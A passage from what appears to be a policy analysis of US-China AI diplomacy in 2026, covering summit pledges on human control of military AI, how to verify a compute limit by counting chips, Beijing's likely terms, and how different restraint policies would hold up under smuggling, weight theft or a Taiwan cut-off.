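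Talks offer a less dangerous route to a mutual limit, although the two governments have made little progress. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued Washington would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from these talks. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations.

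Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The talks cover AI in general, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". The two presidents also agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, the two countries still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* from Brazil's Veja.

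Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act alone in major operations.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's summary calls for human control of AI but does not mention limits on military systems. The report adds that Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi and Biden made a narrower promise in November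 2024 to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with the new promise.

None of this slows frontier development, because a country could keep every promise made so far and still train the largest models it could afford. Bessent presented the military understanding as separate from the AI race, in which he said "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump has sent mixed signals. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but after the summit he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

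The dialogue could still be useful. A working incident channel might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Shared testing methods would also help with any later limit on what models may do, because both governments would have to agree on how to measure compliance.

### Checking a limit on compute

A treaty could limit the number of chips each country has, the size of its training runs or the abilities of its models. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure abilities, so compute is the natural starting point. But a country could break the limit with a small share of its chips. To rule out even one secret cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could train a large model in about five months, the inspectors would have to account for almost all the compute in both countries:

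China: 100,000 ÷ 5.3 million ≈ 1.9%, so they must account for 98%

United States: 100,000 ÷ 38 million ≈ 0.3%, so they must account for 99.7%

Outsiders cannot estimate China's usable compute nearly that accurately. The latest estimates, from the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk, differ by about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for fourteen such clusters. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because smuggled chips do not appear in the sales records that inspectors would compare with what they found in data centres. American records are better, but the United States has so much compute that even a much smaller missing share would worry Beijing.

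A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide completely. It draws roughly 140 megawatts, so satellites and electricity records might reveal it. But ordinary data centres draw power too, and nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or recommending videos. A cheating developer could also split training among smaller sites, although this would slow it down.

Inspectors inside the buildings could learn much more, but they could also expose a laboratory's secret methods to a rival country. They would need enough access to see what the chips were being used for without learning those methods. Until somebody shows how to do this reliably, both governments would probably fear that inspection was a cover for spying.

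A treaty that limited training compute would have to halve the limit every eight months to hold capability steady, because training methods keep improving. Developers are also moving compute from pre-training to post-training, which they can spread over many smaller runs, so a rule that counted only the largest runs would miss much of the training that now improves models.

Rhodium Group's transactional scenario would make an agreement to limit AI development easier to verify and enforce. An American cloud company knows how many chips a Chinese customer rents and can switch them off, while nobody outside China may know how many Huawei chips a Chinese data centre contains. Verification becomes harder as Chinese developers rely more on chips made in China. Strict controls may therefore make a later mutual limit more difficult, even while they lengthen the American lead.

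CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors will monitor the safety of models, not verify chip counts for China, but companies used to working with auditors might find treaty inspections easier to accept.

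### What Beijing would accept

Chinese policy already slows China's AI in one respect. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. But in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, Beijing is accepting less compute now to gain independence later. Managed sales can't keep China dependent on American chips if the Chinese government tells companies not to buy them.

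Beijing's statements on safety leave room for an agreement. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes the state news agency Xinhua. But he also called for open-source development at the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policy documents link openness to wider adoption, common standards and less dependence on foreign technology. Open-source development could conflict with a mutual limit, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A treaty would have to cover the release of models as well as their training.

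Chinese leaders may not be seeking the same kind of AI as the leading American companies. Rendall and colleagues believe China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and urge the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, Beijing would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, and a limit on that alone might be easier to negotiate than one on all advanced AI. But Beijing would probably not accept a limit on chips that left the United States with seven times as much compute. Washington would be just as unlikely to accept equal numbers of chips, since it would have to give up most of its own. A limit on the largest training runs avoids this dispute because it could be the same for both countries.

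### Which forms of restraint would survive a shock

Smuggling, copying, theft and a Taiwan crisis would weaken these policies in different ways.

| Policy | Smuggling | Distillation | Stolen weights | Taiwan cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Shortens the delay | Wins back some months | Could erase the lead in models for a time | Limits on Chinese factories matter more |
| Managed sales | Makes the agreed ratio false | Shrinks the lead at the same ratio | Gives the chips sold a better model to run | Chips already sold stay in China |
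| Threats of sabotage | Clusters are harder to find | Little effect | Copies survive an attack | Destroyed chips are irreplaceable |
| Mutual limit | Makes secret training possible | Makes small training runs more productive | A country gains a model without training it | Inspectors have fewer new chips to count |

Denial is the most resilient approach because no single failure would end it. If half of the controlled chips leak, China still lacks the other half, and it needs chips to run any models it copies or steals. In a long Taiwan crisis, controls on chipmaking equipment and memory would restrain China more than limits on chip sales, because there would be few chips to sell.

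Managed sales and mutual limits are more fragile than export controls because both rely on an accurate count of chips. A smuggling network that moved a million chips would shorten the delay from export controls, but it could make a treaty worthless if the chips went to a secret training site. A limit on training also would not cover a stolen model, so a treaty would need rules on the use of such models, which are even harder to check.

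Threats of sabotage become more dangerous after a cut-off, because data centres are then more valuable targets and the two governments are already close to war.

A cut-off could make a mutual limit easier to check, because almost all new chips in China would come from a few Chinese factories that inspectors could watch. But a government in a confrontation over Taiwan would be unlikely to let its rival's inspectors in, so the two countries would have to agree on the checks before a crisis began.
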